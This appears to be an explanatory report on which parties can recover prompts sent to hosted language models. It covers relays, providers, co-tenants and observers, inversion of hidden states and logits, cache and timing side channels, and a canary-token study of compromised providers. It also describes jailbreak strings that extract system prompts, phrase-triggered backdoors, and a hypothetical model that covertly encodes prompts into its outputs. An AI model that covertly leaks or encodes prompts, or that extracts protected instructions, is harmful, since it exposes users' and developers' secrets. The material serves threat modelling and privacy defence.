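# Who can reconstruct a prompt sent to a hosted language model: what operators can see and outside users cannot

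## How a hosted language model handles a prompt, and who takes part

A hosted language model runs on computers that its users do not control. A person or program sends it text, called the prompt, over the internet, and the model computes a continuation and returns it as the answer. The prompt often has two parts: instructions that a developer wrote in advance and usually hides (the system prompt), and whatever the user types. Either part can be confidential. Withholding the text does not guarantee that it stays secret, because the model turns it into many intermediate numbers, then into probabilities, and then into an answer that crosses a network at measurable times and in measurable sizes. Prompt reconstruction means recovering the text from this data. Who can do it depends largely on which parts of the system they can access.

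Security engineers approach such questions with a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what that party can observe or do. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a manual for writers of internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) describe an attacker by the information, computing power and control over the system it has. They argue that an attacker with enough determination and resources can break nearly any system, so designers have to say which threats they are ignoring. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly describes attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge matters a good deal for prompts, since attackers who have a copy of the model can rerun its computations on their own computers.

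The usual internet threat model fits hosted models badly. Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at both ends of a connection are uncompromised and that an attacker between them can read, delete, alter or forge any packet. Encryption protects well against that attacker. But someone who sends a private question to a hosted model may worry more about the computer at the far end, and Rescorla and Korver call protection against a compromised end "extraordinarily difficult".

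Most research on prompt privacy assumes that the party running the model is a fairly mild, "honest-but-curious" opponent, which runs the computation correctly but tries to learn from what it sees. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a proposal for confidential cloud inference, gives a commercial reason for this assumption. A cloud provider depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if anyone detected tampering, so it follows the protocol. No comparable risk stops it from analysing the prompts and answers it processes, because analysis doesn't change the answers. Nobody has proved this assumption about incentives for any particular company. It seems safer for a large provider than for an intermediary with no reputation to lose.

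### From the patient's browser to the provider

Suppose a clinic's website offers an assistant built by a software firm, the application developer. A patient, the user, types, "I missed two doses of warfarin this week. What should I do?" The browser encrypts the question and sends it to the developer's server. The server decrypts it and puts the system prompt before it, perhaps a page of text that lists the clinic's services, forbids diagnoses and directs certain symptoms to an emergency line. The server adds the name of a model and some settings, and sends the request onward.

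The prompt could go straight to the company that runs the model, but in this example it goes through a relay, an intermediary that forwards requests to one of several inference providers. Relays are also called routers or gateways. OpenRouter, a well-known relay, advertises more than 500 models from over 80 providers through one interface. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 relays, reports that developers use them for lower prices, easier payment, or access to models that are not sold in their region.

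In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how a relay checks the caller's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, passes the answer back as it arrives and records the number of tokens for billing. The request reaches the provider under the relay's account, so the provider may not learn from the account alone that it came from a clinic.

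Encryption covers each leg of this route separately. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, protects data between two machines that have opened a session with each other. A relay ends the developer's session and opens a new one to the provider, and in between it holds the request as plain text. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that when programmers reach a model through a relay, the relay can read their system prompts, the contents of their code repositories and the descriptions of the tools the model may call. The clinic's request makes three encrypted trips, to the developer, to the relay and to the provider, and the software at the end of each trip has the patient's question in readable form.

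Wu and colleagues point out that a request may pass through several intermediaries, so a developer may be able to tell from the answer that something went wrong but not who caused it. The developer can inspect the answers and its account records but usually not what the relay passes on. In the researchers' tests, five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could not determine from these measurements whether those relays had added text or counted tokens differently. The prompt that reaches the model may therefore differ from the one the developer sent, and anyone who reconstructs a prompt from the model's behaviour will recover the version that arrived.

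A network observer, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot or an internet carrier along the route, is outside all of these machines. It sees encrypted data, but also the addresses of both ends, the server's name, and the size and timing of each piece of traffic.

The relay now chooses an inference provider, the company that runs the model, which may not be the model owner, the company that trained it. Makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them, while makers of closed models keep the parameters to themselves and sell access. Walker (2026), who heads the insights team at OpenRouter, writes in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that where a model was built and where it runs are separate decisions. On OpenRouter, 44% of the tokens for Chinese-built models go through providers with headquarters in the United States. About 77% of requests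 are for models that more than one provider serves, so the relay usually has a choice. OpenRouter's home page shows that even Claude Opus 5, a closed model, is available through Google and Amazon as well as Anthropic, which made it. Unless the developer restricts the choice, the patient's question could run at one company on Monday and at another on Tuesday. The provider may also rent its machines from a cloud company, which adds the hardware's owner to the parties involved.

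From here on, "operator" means the party that controls the machines and software that run the model, and "outside user" means someone who can only send requests and read what the interface returns. The patient is an outside user. The developer is also an outside user in relation to the provider, although it may receive more from the interface than it shows the patient.

### Inside the model

The provider's software first joins the system prompt and the patient's question into a single sequence, with markers that label each part. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes the format of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, as encoding a hierarchy of roles. The labels indicate which instructions should take precedence, but the model still processes all the parts as one sequence from beginning to end.

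The software then cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. The conversion is just as easy to reverse, so anyone with the list of token numbers and the vocabulary can recover the prompt.

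What follows is harder to read. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, give the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3 8B, a small model by current standards: a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The model looks up each token number in a table and replaces it with a list of 4,096 numbers, its embedding. The first layer computes a new list of the same length for every token, the second layer works on the output of the first, and so on to the top. These lists are the hidden states. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, the hidden states after layer *l* are

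h_l(x) = ψ_l(E(T(x)))

where x is the prompt, T cuts it into tokens, E looks up the embeddings and ψ_l stands for the first *l* layers. Chance plays no part in this formula, so the same prompt in the same model gives the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences between machines. There are also a great many of them: 32 layers of 4,096 numbers make 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a prompt of a thousand tokens.

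Each layer mixes information between tokens by a step called attention. For every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides write the result for token *i* as a weighted sum,

output_i = Σ_j softmax(q_i · k_j / √d) v_j

where d is the length of a key vector and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A token whose key matches the query well contributes more of its value. In the models at issue here the sum runs only over the token itself and the tokens before it. The last token of the prompt can therefore draw on everything in front of it, the hidden instructions included.

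Because of that one-way flow, later tokens cannot change the key or value of a token the model has already processed. The server therefore stores both in a KV cache instead of computing them again for each new word of the answer. A provider may also keep this cache after the request ends and reuse it when another request begins with the same text, which is called prefix caching. The clinic's system prompt is well suited to this because it is identical for every patient. Programs that call a model repeatedly gain even more, because they resend the same long context at each step. Walker reports that the number of providers that cached more than 90% of such traffic on OpenRouter rose from 2 of 35 in January 2026 to 11 of 54 in September. Prefix caching also involves the co-tenant, another customer whose requests run on the same machines or share the same cache.

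Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain parallel subnetworks called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. According to *LLMs4All*, the smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion for any one token. Running such a model also produces a record of which experts handled which token, called the expert selection, which exists on the server alongside the hidden states.

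In distributed inference, several parties each hold a few consecutive layers of one model. Each party after the first receives hidden states from the one before it, runs its own layers and passes the result on. Dong and colleagues mention one such system, PETAL, that can handle models of up to 405 billion parameters. They also describe safety auditors, outside firms that might examine hidden states for signs of factual errors or attempts to break the model's rules. These auditors and the later parties in the chain can do their work without receiving the text of the prompt.

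At the top of the stack, the model turns the hidden state of the last token into logits, one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function, the same one as in attention, converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the next step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it appends that token to the sequence and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. This repeats until the answer is complete, and the provider commonly streams each token back as soon as it is generated. The answer returns through the relay and the developer's server to the patient in encrypted pieces, whose timing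 roughly follows the pace at which the tokens are generated.

The patient receives only the chosen tokens. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes a hosted model in the same way: the user gets the final sequence, and the service provider can see whatever runs on the ordinary graphics processors. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) adds that users cannot see the model's parameters or internals, yet must send their prompts word for word. Some interfaces return more than the chosen tokens. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes services that return the probability of every token, services that return only the most likely few or answer requests about particular tokens, and services that return only text, in some cases with a setting that lets the user raise or lower a token's logit.

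### One company, several roles

Unusually many parties handle the clinic's request. One company often fills several roles, and different people can fill the same role in different arrangements.

| Role | Clinic's assistant, through a relay | Model maker's own chat app | Open-weight model split among several parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | the patient | the subscriber | whoever submits the prompt |
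| Application developer | the software firm | the model maker | often the user |
| Relay | the relay company | none | none |
| Inference provider | the company that the relay picks | the model maker | the participants jointly |
| Model owner | the company that trained the model | the model maker | the company that published the weights |
| Hardware owner | the provider or a cloud company | the model maker or a cloud company | each participant, for its own machine |
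| Participant in distributed inference | none | none | each holder of some layers |
| Co-tenant | the provider's other customers | other subscribers | others who use the same machines |
| Network observer | anyone on the route | anyone on the route | also anyone between two participants |

The owner of an open-weight model may have no contact with the request, but by publishing the weights it has given every other party in the table the means to repeat the computation.

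### Two secrets

The system prompt belongs to the developer, and the likely attacker is the user. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues describe system prompts as instructions that often contain a product's proprietary details. A competitor can open the clinic's website like anyone else. The relay and the provider can also read the system prompt, but the developer gave it to them to get an answer, and most studies of system prompt secrecy don't treat them as attackers.

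Users already know what they typed, so an attacker trying to recover that text has to be on the serving side or between the user and the server: the provider, the relay, the hardware owner, a participant in distributed inference, a co-tenant or a network observer. Ye and colleagues use the example of the last participant in a distributed inference chain, which receives hidden states or the finished answer but never the user's prompt.

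The attackers also get different amounts of evidence. A system prompt stays the same across thousands of requests, and the user can put any question after it and collect as many answers as the service allows. The patient's question is usually sent only once. Ye and colleagues reflect this in their set-up by using several outputs for each system prompt and one for each user prompt.

A user can try to persuade a model to repeat its system prompt. Researchers call the messages that attempt this jailbreak strings, and Morris and colleagues collected and tested 20. These strings work through the model's ordinary behaviour, by getting it to follow the attacker's request over the developer's. A developer can defend against them by instructing the model to refuse or by filtering its answers.

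An attacker can reconstruct a prompt without the model disclosing it, by taking a signal that the computation produces anyway, such as a vector of probabilities or a set of hidden states, and working backwards to a text that would have caused it. One method is to train a second model on many prompts and the signals they produce, so that it learns to map signals to prompts. Another is to start from a guess, run it through a copy of the model and adjust it until its hidden states come close to the observed ones. With a copy of the model, the attacker can also check a finished guess by running it and comparing the numbers. A user who has coaxed a page of instructions out of a chatbot cannot check it this way, and the model may have made part of it up.

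## What each party can observe, and which views contain others

The patient's question about warfarin leaves traces at every stage it passes through, and most of the parties handling it can read only some of those traces. The table lists what each party can normally see when no special hardware keeps the machines' owner out. Returned log probabilities are the logarithms of whatever token probabilities the interface sends back with the answer.

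| Party | Prompt text | Hidden states | KV cache | Expert selections | Full logits | Returned log probabilities | Answer | Timing and packet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | own question only | no | no | no | no | if the application shows them | yes | own requests |
| Application developer | yes | no | no | no | no | if the provider returns them | yes | its users' requests |
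| Relay | yes | no | no | no | no | if the provider returns them | yes | requests it forwards |
| Inference provider | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware owner, if a separate company | in memory | in memory | in memory | in memory | in memory | in memory | in memory | yes |
| Later participant in distributed inference | no | at its own layers | at its own layers | at its own layers | last participant only | last participant only | last participant only | traffic with its neighbours |
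| Co-tenant | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | own requests, which other customers' requests can speed up or slow down |
| Network observer | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"In memory" means that the data sit on a machine the company controls, although it would have to go looking for them.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of hosted-model security, groups providers and intermediaries into a single class of adversary with a full view of prompts and outputs. That is fair for the text itself, but the relay's row has "no" in all the middle columns, where the provider's row has "yes". This difference matters less than it looks, because a relay that forwards a request to an open-weight model can run the same model on the same text and produce the hidden states itself.

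Some of the "no" entries for outside users depend only on the operator's settings. vLLM is an open-source program for running models as a service, and its *Routed Experts Replay* documents a flag that makes the server attach the expert selections to each answer. The flag is for people who train models by reinforcement learning and need to repeat the routing exactly. An operator who left it on for a public service would give every caller the expert selections, which normally stay on the server.

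### Why an earlier signal contains a later one

Information theory measures how much an observer learns about one quantity by seeing another. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which that uncertainty falls, on average, once the observer has seen Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Let X be the prompt, Y some signal, and Z anything that a machine computes from Y without looking at X again. The data-processing inequality then holds:

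I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a signal cannot add information about the prompt. Anyone who holds Y can compute Z and then do whatever a holder of Z could do. This is still true if the processing includes random steps, as long as the randomness is independent of the prompt, because the holder of Y can generate the same kind of randomness.

With the weights fixed, one step of a language model has this shape, running from prompt to hidden states to logits to next token. So

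H(X) ≥ I(X; hidden states) ≥ I(X; logits) ≥ I(X; next token)

Each layer computes the keys and values in the KV cache from the hidden states that enter it, and the router picks experts using hidden states too. So neither the KV cache nor the expert selections can carry more information about the prompt than the full set of hidden states. The inequality doesn't establish whether expert selections or logits carry more, because the model computes neither from the other.

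The step from the final hidden state to the logits loses almost no information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone with the probabilities can recover that hidden state, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, so a service that returned full probabilities would in effect reveal it. The method takes the logarithm of each probability, subtracts the log probability of one reference token, and keeps as many of the results as the hidden state has numbers. It fails if the chosen tokens have nearly redundant rows in the matrix that turns the hidden state into logits, so in practice the researchers keep a random set with 100 extra tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 probabilities can replace all 100,277.

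Most of the loss of information about the prompt happens when the software picks a token. Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after at 16-bit precision. Some bits differed even far from the replaced word, but many of these differences were in the probabilities of tokens so unlikely that the software would hardly ever pick them. A user who sees only the chosen token sees almost none of these differences.

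The chain only compares signals from the same step. The model produces new logits for every token of the answer, and later logits may expose something that the first did not. A long answer can therefore give an attacker more information than the first logits alone. In tests by Nazir and colleagues on Llama 2 Chat, an older open model from Meta, an attack that used one full vector of probabilities recovered 17.0% of hidden prompts exactly, while an attack that used only output text recovered 21.1%. An operator who records every step still has more information than an outside user, since it has both the answer and everything that led to it.

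*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to and including that token. Someone who obtained only the tenth token's hidden states would learn nothing from them about the eleventh token beyond what they could guess from the earlier text.

### Signals that bypass the logits

Whether a request can reuse a prefix cache depends on the new prompt and on what other customers sent earlier. Reusing the cache leaves the logits unchanged apart from rounding, so someone with a perfect copy of them couldn't tell whether there had been a cache hit, but a co-tenant who measured response times might be able to.

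Power draw can also reveal information that the logits don't, because it depends on all the numbers that pass through the chip, including those that never affect the logits. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compress part of a conversation into a fixed-size memory. In one experiment, someone with an ordinary account on a shared graphics processor read the power draw of the whole device and inferred the age of the person behind an earlier private conversation. The account holder saw no private text, answers or internal numbers from the model, but needed considerable help, including repeated requests made of public text, reference conversations and calibration within the same session.

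Timing can also reveal information about length. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack in which one tenant of a shared processor detects when another tenant's request starts and ends by watching delays in the movement of memory pages. For 20 prompts on Google's Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, running time grew linearly with the number of tokens, so the attacker can estimate length from the duration. The attack assumes that the attacker has identified the model and that the server handles one request at a time. Large providers usually batch many requests together, which should make the attack harder.

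When a service streams one token per encrypted packet, each packet's length reveals the length of its token. Packet sizes are therefore derived from the answer and come last in the chain, so a network observer can't learn more about the prompt from them than the user can from the answer. The observer also sees packet arrival times, which the inequality doesn't cover.

So the parties can't be ranked in a single order, with each one's view containing the next. Zhou and colleagues likewise decline to rank their classes of adversary by strength, because a side-channel observer sees no content but can observe other customers. The patient can read an answer that the co-tenant never sees, while the co-tenant can pick up hints about strangers' requests that the patient's answers don't contain.

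### Counting bits in a 32-token prompt

Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, worked with 32-token passages and the smaller gpt-oss model, whose vocabulary has 201,088 entries. If every token were equally likely, identifying one would take

log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits

and identifying all 32 would take about 564 bits. That corresponds to some 10^170 possible prompts. It is a ceiling, and real text falls well below it, because language is predictable. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so learning that the next word is "all" resolves only about 1.2 bits. An attacker who knows that the text is a patient's message to a clinic starts with a further advantage.

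A test of whether the cache already holds a particular text returns only yes or no, so it yields at most one bit, and an attacker would need at least 564 tests to recover the full 564 bits. A test yields a whole bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the attacker blindly guesses one token out of 201,088, the answer is almost certain to be no, and the test yields less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Finding each token this way would take about 100,000 guesses on average, or more than three million for the whole prompt.

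An attacker learns much more from each test when the guesses are good. If a language model suggests a candidate that has a 44% chance of being right, a single test yields 0.99 bits of information. The attack therefore depends largely on how well the attacker can predict text, because the cache only shows whether a guess is right.

An answer can carry more information. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a paper on stealing model parameters through an interface, uses the fact that one returned token can carry at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which here is the same 17.6 bits. A 32-token answer could therefore contain the whole prompt, as it would if the model repeated it, but an answer that tells the patient to ring the clinic contains much less of it.

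### What a signal can hold and what an attacker can get out of it

The capacity of a signal is the most information it could carry, and it can mislead in both directions. A large signal may contain little about the prompt. At a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, the hidden state of one token at one layer takes up 65,536 bits, but it can't carry more than 564 bits about a 32-token prompt, because that is all the information the prompt has. Nuriyev and Kulp put a very loose ceiling of 363 bits per token on the expert selections, and warn against reading it as information about the token's identity.

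In the other direction, a signal may determine the prompt completely and still be hard to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. An RSA-encrypted message has the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For an observer without that power the encrypted message is nearly worthless. They propose a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account:

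I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of prediction methods the observer can use, X is what the observer sees, and Y is what it wants to know. H_V is the average error, in bits, of the best method in V, without X in the first term and with X in the second. Processing can create information by this measure, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. For example, decryption lets a limited observer predict more.

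With prompts, too, a more informative signal is not always easier to use. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that hidden states almost always determine the text, but someone still has to find the text that matches them. A user whose chatbot reveals its system prompt has, in principle, a less informative signal than an operator with the hidden states, but can read the prompt immediately. The order of signals therefore shows only who could learn more with unlimited skill and computing power.

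A decoder's poor result doesn't set an upper limit on how much of a prompt can be recovered from a signal. Nuriyev and Kulp tested two decoders on the same kind of record, the expert selections at all 24 layers. A small network that processed each token separately identified 63.1% of tokens correctly, and a larger one that processed all 32 positions together identified 91.2%. A limit derived from counting the signal's bits applies to every possible decoder.

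Arguments about unique hidden states usually assume exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran models with different batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size moved the hidden states by a median of about 1%, roughly eight times as much as in float16, which uses more of its bits for precision. This sometimes changed the model's first choice for the next token. Classifiers trained to read the hidden states mostly gave the same verdicts, so an attacker can still learn a lot from hidden states with this much noise. But anyone who checks a guessed prompt by comparing hidden states has to allow for some mismatch.

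### Passive, query-based and active access

How a party gets its signals also matters. Passive access means reading what other people's requests produce. Query-based access means sending one's own requests and reading the results. Active access means changing the computation.

The operator has passive access by default. It can record a user's request without sending anything itself, and the answer need not reveal the recording. Ordinary software already supports this. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes an option, intended for research and training other models, that writes each request's hidden states to a file along with the prompt's token IDs. vLLM can also record expert selections. For a 100-token prompt in a model with 40 expert layers and 22 experts per token, it stores 88,000 expert IDs, and in vLLM's tests the recording reduced throughput by about 2%. The records can have gaps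 because vLLM inserts a placeholder wherever it reused a prefix cache, and it discards the earlier record if it has to interrupt and restart a request.

Some operators have other reasons to read hidden states, such as safety monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes safety monitors built from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. These monitors often catch problems earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text. Khatri reports that the use of probes in deployed systems is growing. A probe tests for a property such as deception and doesn't reconstruct the prompt, but the software that feeds it has the numbers a reconstruction would need.

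The operator can also make its own training data without using anyone's secret prompts. Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss over 100 million tokens of public web text and saved the expert selections for each passage, which gave them matched pairs of text and signal. An operator can make as many such pairs as it wants for any signal on its machines, using the exact model, settings and hardware that will later process the real requests.

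Having a model's weights makes it easier to reconstruct a prompt. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), the operator of an application platform typically has them, while an outside attacker knows none of the model's internals. Outsiders can sometimes get the weights too. Ye and colleagues observe that the Chinese model makers Qwen and DeepSeek publish the weights of models that they also offer as web services. A user still has to know which model is answering, but can often find out. Zhou and colleagues cite a tool that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) assumes, for similar reasons, that an attacker can get the base model, and adds that some open-model licences may require a provider to name it.

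Even so, the published weights may not be the ones in use. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit by Gao and others of nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints, 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the official weights. This may have an innocent explanation, since providers compress models to save money, but an outsider who practises on the official version would be practising on a slightly different model, while the operator can use the deployed one.

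An operator with active access can change the computation as well as observe it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a provider could cheat by running a cheaper model than the client paid for, returning canned responses, or altering the results. A malicious employee could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, then delete the evidence from the training set. The client can't detect this behaviour without knowing the phrase. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers a compromised server that sees hidden states and can tamper with weights, hidden states or prompts.

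Both works mostly address wrong answers. For prompt secrecy, the chain of inequalities is much less reassuring against an active operator, because it holds for a given set of weights and an active operator can choose the weights. If some protection hid the text from the operator but left the operator in control of the model, the operator could install a version that copies the prompt into the answer or encodes it in the expert selections. Each signal would still carry no more information about the prompt than the one before it, but all of them would carry a lot. The usual honest-but-curious assumption rules this out by definition. NIST treats the ability to modify a model's parameters as a separate capability from query access, and notes that public fine-tuning services give customers a limited form of it.

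### What the outsider gains by asking again

An outside user gets a thin signal, but can ask for it many times. The information from N replies Z₁ to Z_N about a secret T adds up by the chain rule:

I(Z₁, …, Z_N; T) = Σ I(Z_n; T | Z₁, …, Z_{n−1})

Each term counts only what is new. Asking the same question twice of a model that always picks its likeliest token adds nothing, so the attacker has to vary the questions or rely on random sampling. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive from this a minimum number of queries. If the secret is one of K equally likely strings, each reply leaks at most I bits, and the attacker accepts a failure rate of ε, then

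N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I

For the 32-token prompt and a 5% failure rate, this gives at least 535 queries if each leaks one bit. If each reply is a single token that leaks the full 17.6 bits, 31 queries are enough. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses a simpler version, dividing the secret's entropy by the leak per query, and notes that an attacker may ask a series of safe-looking questions that each reveal little.

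Kaneko and Baldwin also apply a shorter formula, log₂(1/ε)/I, to every kind of secret. Taken literally, it can't be right. If one reply reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, it carries one bit and no more queries are needed, but the formula gives more than four queries at a 5% failure rate. It makes more sense as a rule of thumb for weak, noisy signals, where the number of queries should be inversely proportional to the leak per query.

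The experiments support this. They covered seven models, with a cap of 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, provoke harmful answers and restore material that a model had been made to forget. A system prompt counted as extracted when the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. Attacks needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when the model's visible reasoning was available. The proportional rule held only for attackers who adjusted each query to the previous replies. The extra signals hardly reduced the count for attackers who worked through a fixed stock of paraphrases. The bits in these experiments measure how much a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds, not how much of the prompt's text it reveals.

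A single reply can also reveal more than one bit. *Spore* (2026), which describes a method for extracting private information by questioning a model, estimates that GPT-5.4 reveals more than one bit per query, because each reply contains several tokens. The estimate relies on Kaneko and Baldwin's shorter formula, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

Outsiders can sometimes get a fuller view by repeating queries, if the interface allows it. Where a service lets callers add a bias to a token's logit, a caller can search for the smallest bias that makes the model pick that token. That bias shows how far the token's logit was below the top one, and repeating the search for other tokens lets the caller rebuild the probabilities that the service withheld. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* calculates that any such attack needs at least 1.53 to 3.57 queries per logit for 6 to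 23 bits of precision, and its best attack needed only about one more. Nazir and colleagues' method would then recover the top hidden state, up to an unknown matrix, from a few thousand logits. Zhou and colleagues report that providers have since restricted both log probabilities and logit bias.

These methods work on the clinic's system prompt because it is the same in every request. The patient asks about warfarin only once, so an outsider cannot make repeated attempts to recover that question unless a cache still holds it.

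## Why the operator normally holds the prompt as plain text

The patient's question about warfarin reaches the inference provider's servers as readable text, which is the form the software there needs. The provider therefore doesn't have to make repeated attempts to recover it.

### Where the encryption ends

Companies have long encrypted the data they store and the data they send over networks. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that this protection ends once a model starts to process a prompt. The prompt then sits in memory as plain text, where the host operating system can read it. So can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access to the machine.

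On most services, a gateway at the edge of the provider's network holds the keys for the TLS session and decrypts the request well before it reaches the model. The gateway has to do this because the account credential, model name and settings are all inside the encrypted part. The provider may encrypt the request again before sending it to the machine with the graphics processors, but it controls both ends of that connection, so the second layer protects against someone tapping the internal network but not against the operator.

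The request can't simply stay encrypted until the answer is ready, because each program that handles it uses its content. The tokeniser matches strings of characters against the vocabulary, and a well-encrypted "warfarin" would look like random bytes and match nothing useful. The scheduler, which decides which requests share a processor, needs the number of tokens to work out how much memory a request will take. If the provider uses prefix caching, the software also has to compare the start of the new prompt with prompts it has already processed. The model uses each token's number to look up its embedding, so a scrambled number would retrieve the wrong one. To return the answer, the software turns the chosen tokens into text, may run a safety filter over it, and encrypts it at the edge of the provider's network.

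Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, and some hardware can hide a program's memory from the machine's owner, but an ordinary service uses neither, so its operator has no need to reconstruct prompts. Even Nuriyev and Kulp's better decoder got some tokens wrong, while the operator of the same server has the exact tokens from the tokeniser. An operator would find reconstruction useful only if it lacked the text, for instance because it had deleted its logs but still held cached tensors, or because the system was designed never to give it the text.

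### Where copies arise

The copy in memory usually lasts about as long as the request. Other copies last longer, and software makes most of them automatically.

The relay may be the first place that stores a copy of the clinic's request. A relay can bill by token count without storing any text, but developers often want a log of requests so that they can see why one failed. The provider's gateway may keep a similar log. If the model server crashes or returns an error, engineers will want the input that caused it, and an error report may include it. Safety software may scan the question for signs of abuse and save anything suspicious for a person to review. The provider may also set aside a sample of requests to test a new version of the model. Records kept for other purposes can also include the prompt, as vLLM's hidden-state files do.

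According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, providers commonly store prompts and answers for operations, training, safety, abuse monitoring and other business purposes, and may keep them for days or months, or indefinitely. Each copy can have its own readers and deletion date, and a company can't delete a copy it doesn't know about.

Someone can read such copies without attacking the model. In 2025 Cybernews researchers found an open database belonging to Vyro AI, a Pakistani company whose apps include the image generator ImagineArt. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes 116 gigabytes of live logs, which held users' prompts and the tokens that kept them signed in. The database covered only two to seven days at a time, but search engines for internet-connected devices had indexed it in mid-February, and the researchers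 found it on 22 April. Anyone who had checked it regularly in between could have collected about two months of prompts. This leak was also on the application developer's side, and the clinic's software firm could make the same mistake even if its inference provider did everything right.

### The Dragos canary study

On 19 November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of where prompts go after they leave the customer. HD Moore, its chief research officer, led the work. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Security researchers call such bait canary tokens. Nobody has a legitimate reason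 to use them, so any use is a warning.

UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider. When someone used a key, the team could therefore look up which prompt had contained it, when they had sent it and to whom. This didn't show where along the route the prompt had leaked, since a request may pass through several companies. To narrow that down, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to use of the secrets. The team also tried to map the routes using nested error messages and image downloads. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that this produced about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system the researchers couldn't identify.

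A login with a planted key is stronger evidence of an attacker than a visit to a planted link. Security software sometimes opens links automatically to check for threats, so a visit shows that some system extracted the link from the prompt, but not that a person read it. Someone who tries an AWS key and then looks for more credentials is almost certainly an attacker.

The evidence of break-ins is the strongest part of the study because the attackers used the planted AWS keys. Dragos found signs of compromise at three hosting providers, the earliest dating from mid-July, and Constantin reports that none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. According to UA.News, they then checked their access to Amazon's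 file storage and to two services that hold passwords and settings, tried to switch on AI models in the accounts, and added users of their own so they could get back in. The planted keys turned up in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Because the providers processed real customers' requests alongside the bait, Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

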